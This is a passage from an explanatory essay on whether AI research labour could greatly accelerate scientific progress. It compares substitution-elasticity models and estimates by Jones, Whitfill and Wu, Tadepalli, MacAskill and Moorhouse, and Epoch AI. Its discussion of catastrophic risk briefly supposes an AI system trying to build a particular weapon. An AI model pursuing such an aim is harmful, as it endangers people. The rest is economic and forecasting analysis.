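output = (0.5√K + 0.5√E)².

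Now ten times as much thinking gives 4.3 times the output, and output has no ceiling. The laboratory could stop experimenting (E = 0) and make up for it with four times as much thinking. The pure "just ask" argument works only if the elasticity is above 1, because at 1 or below, no experiments means no output.

| Thinking multiplied by | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
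|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| No limit | 2 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

When the elasticity is below 1, small differences in it greatly change the ceiling on the research speed-up. With equal weights, the ceiling is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, about 10 at 0.77 and 512 at 0.9. Giving thinking 90 per cent of the weight raises the ceiling at 0.5 from 2 to 10.

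### What is the true value?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research, where experiments mostly consume computing power. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they could check how much more of it the companies used per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean clever researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing.

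But larger AI models need larger experiments. When Whitfill and Wu counted experiments close to the size of each company's biggest models, the elasticity was about zero, which would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments. The same data therefore support both sides, depending on how experiments are counted. There were only 27 data points, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that research always used a third as much computing as training did. This assumption fixes the number of big experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

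For science more broadly, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) relies on a 2019 study by Benjamin Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor. They analysed hundreds of scientific and technical fields separately, and their result for the typical field corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5. However, they measured how a team's output depends on its members. A weak co-author may hold back a paper, but that is little evidence about whether a brilliant one could replace an experiment.

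Jones also argues from experience. His computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. This is good evidence that speeding up one task does little to speed up research as a whole, but weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which would speed up every kind of thinking at once.

All of these estimates come from fairly modest changes in the mix of inputs. Nobody has observed a laboratory with a million times the usual amount of thinking per experiment. At that extreme, the elasticity might fall if useful thoughts run out, or rise if the AI finds ways to rely on fewer experiments.

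### What the remaining tasks do to the total

Jones models the bottleneck in a whole research project made up of many tasks. People do some of the tasks and machines do the others, where machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory divides a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible, and gives a task to a machine only when that is cheaper than paying a person for the same result. In his main examples, the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 and a third of the budget goes on things other than staff.

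If machines became infinitely good at everything they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. The machines' tasks accounted for a third of what was holding the project back, so removing that constraint makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on people, which gives another factor of 1.5. If AI could perform only half of the machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

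The gains become large when AI also takes over work from people. If it takes over a quarter of the human tasks and machines are infinitely good, progress is four times as fast. If it takes over 90 per cent, progress is 225 times as fast, because only a fifteenth of the original obstacles remain and the whole budget can go towards them (15 × 15 = 225).

That last figure requires both AI and laboratory equipment to be infinitely good. If half of the machine tasks were experiments that AI could not improve, the same model would give a gain of about 18 instead of 225. Even that gain depends on the laboratory being able to speed up the remaining tasks by spending more on them. If those tasks consist of waiting for cells to grow, spending more doesn't help and the gain is only about 4.

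Jones finds that AI could not make research ten times faster, however intelligent it was, until it took over roughly half of the tasks people now do. If it did 80 per cent of those tasks, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as they are now to reach that speed. The number of tasks an AI can do therefore matters more than how brilliantly it does them. Jones applies this to Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If people still had to do more than half of their present research tasks in the physical world, even millions of geniuses would not achieve a tenfold speed-up.

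But the remaining tasks need not stay the same. Tadepalli (2026) uses a similar model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips or human researchers. The elasticity between tasks is 0.61, so research has a ceiling at any given moment, but the ceiling rises as AI improves and takes over more tasks. Research can reach about six times the human-only level if AI can do half of the tasks, and about 370 times that level if it can do 90 per cent.

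Progress kept accelerating in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. The biggest uncertainty was how quickly AI systems become cheaper to run, since an AI that can do every task is of limited use if there are too few copies. Tadepalli deliberately left out the computing power that experiments need. The simulations therefore test whether AI thinking can replace human thinking, and someone who believes experiments are the bottleneck can still accept the result.

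Jones sees a second bottleneck outside the laboratory. The economy depends on many fields, and the ones that improve slowly limit overall growth, so a tenfold gain in software alone would not make everything else ten times better. He still thinks a much smaller acceleration would be momentous. If productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 per cent a year, living standards would be about 50 times higher after 150 years.

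### A century of progress in a decade

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect far more in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025). AI systems of a given ability were becoming about ten times cheaper to run each year, and the computing power available to run them was growing about 2.5-fold. If these trends continued once AI matched human researchers, AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent.

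They then work out how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in ten years. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so progress ten times as fast requires about 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so effort has to keep growing by 40 per cent a year, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. By the end, effort has to be about 620 times its starting level.

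Even their cautious scenario goes far beyond that. It assumes that companies can't make training runs any larger and that AI doesn't accelerate its own development. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which they calculate would bring more than 300 years of progress. (Their text later gives the low estimate as ten billion-fold, but that doesn't match their own table.)

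These figures cover only the thinking part of research. To allow for laboratories and experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse raise the required increase from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. They support this with a formula that gives thinking a weight of 70 per cent and physical inputs 30 per cent. But the formula sets the elasticity of substitution between the two at 1, so physical limits slow progress but never cap it.

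Their conclusion depends on that choice. With the same weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited thinking would raise total research effort only 3.3-fold (1/0.3) unless physical inputs also grew. A 620-fold increase with a fixed stock of laboratories would require an elasticity above about 0.84, even with unlimited thinking. The evidence doesn't rule out an elasticity that high, but Jones's figure for a typical field is well below it.

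MacAskill and Moorhouse concede some of this in a footnote. They consider a model in which AIs do the easily divided work first and then increasingly wait for experiments that must happen one after another. In that model, a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises productivity growth from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent. That is just above the 15 per cent they need, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They say the case "no longer seems clear" under those assumptions.

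They give three reasons for expecting the acceleration anyway. First, overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine did not advance. Second, with so much thinking available, AIs could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning the most useful experiments, and people would have a strong incentive to pay for more experiments. Third, AIs would have advantages that no human team has, such as expertise in many fields at once and the ability to study a new subject for the equivalent of a million years.

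The second reason is the strongest, because the supply of experiments may not stay fixed. In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory with unlimited thinking needs only five times as many experiments to get ten times the output. Robots could plausibly run that many, except where each experiment depends on the last.

The first reason conflicts with Jones's second bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that fast fields can make up for slow ones, whereas Jones expects the slow ones to limit overall progress. Which view is right matters a great deal for living standards but less for catastrophic risk. An AI trying to build a particular weapon would need progress only in the fields relevant to that weapon, so a century of progress in theoretical economics would not help it and slow progress in dentistry would not delay it.

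### One technology at a time

In July 2026 Epoch AI proposed a way to avoid relying on such averages. A researcher would precisely define one technology, such as a space probe that can land in another star system and build copies of itself. The researcher would state assumptions about the AI, including how many copies exist, how fast they think, how much computing each one needs and what equipment they control. The researcher would then estimate how long those AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need. Changing the assumptions one at a time would show which ones matter.

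Epoch AI knows of only one public example. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that it could double in size in weeks. The 90-day estimate for a Covid-19 vaccine without rules is similar, but scientists had already developed the vaccine's ingredients.

To answer the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do, Epoch AI suggests starting with AIs that only match top human experts. If a billion of them could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. The reverse doesn't follow, because a superintelligence might succeed where human-level experts failed. But their failure would at least show which step the superintelligence had to do better.

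Epoch AI uses two examples to show that such early analysis can work, Tsiolkovsky's rocket calculation and Arthur C. Clarke's plan for communications satellites. Clarke proposed the satellites about 19 years before they became practical. A satellite orbiting above the equator, roughly 42,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre, circles once a day and so stays above the same point. Three of them, evenly spaced, can relay radio and telephone signals to almost the whole world.

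Epoch AI admits that it selected these examples and that the record might look much worse if we could see all the failed attempts. Even the successes were only partly right. Clarke worked out the orbit from centuries-old physics, but he imagined the satellites as crewed space stations. The first working satellite reached that orbit in 1964. It carried no crew and depended on transistors and rockets that did not exist when he wrote.
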